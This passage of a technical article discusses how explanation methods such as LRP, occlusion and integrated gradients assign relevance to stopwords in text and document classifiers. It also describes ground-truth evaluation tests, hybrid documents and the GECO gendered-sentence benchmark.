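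LayoutLMv3 receives each word along with its place in the sequence and its place on the page, and Saifullah and colleagues add up the relevance of all three to get the word's relevance. When they applied occlusion to receipts, words made up 31% of the top 10% of features, places in the sequence 38% and places on the page 31%. A stopword next to a price could therefore rank high because of its position alone.

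The methods disagree on whether text matters much for classifying scanned documents. The table shows the make-up of the top features for LayoutLMv3 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of documents of 16 types. Integrated gradients sums the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input. Raw attention gives no separate values for places.

| Method | Words | Place in the sequence | Place on the page | Image |
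|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 55% | 7% | 21% | 18% |
| Occlusion | 19% | 9% | 13% | 59% |
| Raw attention | 17% | – | – | 83% |

Finally, the tasks differ. Saifullah and colleagues write that stopwords should have no relevance to any particular class when a model classifies documents. That seems too strong for document types. A letter consists of sentences and a budget mostly of numbers and headings, so the presence of "the" and "of" is decent evidence for a letter. The model did also use more obvious signs, such as "Dear" and "Mr." for letters, and some doubtful ones, such as "Tobacco" for several unrelated types. (The collection comes from the tobacco industry.)

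Rahimi and colleagues' ranking covers only prediction of the next word of a story, and it doesn't show whether a word made that next word more or less likely, because their gradient scores are always positive. The ranking also depends on the layer. Function words rank low over the whole model, but no lower than nouns in its last layer. When relevance was calculated separately for each layer, it differed between parts of speech in the early layers but averaged about 0.1 for every part of speech in the last. The last layer gave almost all the relevance to the most recent position, whichever word was there, and each word is in that position in one window out of ten.

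### Tests with known answers

None of these comparisons has an independent record of which words should be relevant. Two kinds of test are meant to provide one by using constructed texts.

In 2018, Nina Poerner, Hinrich Schütze and Benjamin Roth proposed testing explanations on hybrid documents, which join sentences from different documents, such as newsgroup posts. If a classifier assigns the mixture to medicine, the most relevant word should be in a sentence from a medical post. The test needs no human judgements about individual words. They applied it to several kinds of neural network. From this test and a second one on grammatical agreement, they found that LRP was among the most effective methods, along with DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP) and a variant of LIME that samples continuous stretches of text.

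The test suits explanations with one value per position. A linear classifier's relevance for a word has no position, so one has to pick an occurrence of the top word. If only one of ten sentences is medical, and the top word is "the", which occurs once in each of eight sentences including the medical one, a random pick is right one time in eight. If the top word is "kidney" and it occurs only in the medical sentence, the pick is always right.

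The test penalises stopword relevance, but a low score doesn't establish that the explanation is unfaithful. The linear classifier does add up the contributions of "the" from all eight sentences that contain it. A network could do something similar, and a correct explanation of it would then score poorly. A low score could therefore result from a problem with either the model or the explanation method, though a high score is reassuring about both.

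The other approach controls the words themselves. GECO, which Rick Wilming and colleagues presented in 2024, contains each sentence in a male and a female version that differ only in their gendered words. A classifier has to determine which version it has been given, so only those words have any statistical relation to the answer.

For a linear classifier on ideal data of this kind, we can work out the weight of "the" exactly. Suppose every sentence has both versions in the training set, and they differ only in "he" and "she". Exchanging these two words and also exchanging the two labels leaves the training set as it was, so it must leave the trained weights consistent as well. The weight of "she" is therefore the negative of the weight of "he". The weight of "the" must equal its own negative, which is only possible if it is zero. The same goes for the bias, so "the" gets no relevance from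 that either. (The squared penalty guarantees that there is only one best set of weights.)

On such data, any relevance for "the" in a linear classifier's explanation would be a mistake by both standards in the dispute over suppressors, because the word is unrelated to the category and the classifier doesn't use it. In real English, though, "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", so one can't simply exchange the words in pairs, and "the" could get a small weight that corrects for the difference. Splitting the two versions of a sentence between training and test data would also reintroduce chance differences.

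Explanations of a pretrained transformer are harder to judge. The model may have learned from other text that "nurse" occurs more often with "she", and it could use this association even though "nurse" is equally common in both versions here. In that case, an explanation that highlights "nurse" would fail the benchmark even though the model does use the word. Wilming and colleagues found that explanations matched the gendered words better when they retrained more of the model's layers on GECO, and that retraining the embeddings was particularly helpful. Since the explanation methods stayed the same, at least some of the earlier errors must have depended on the model.
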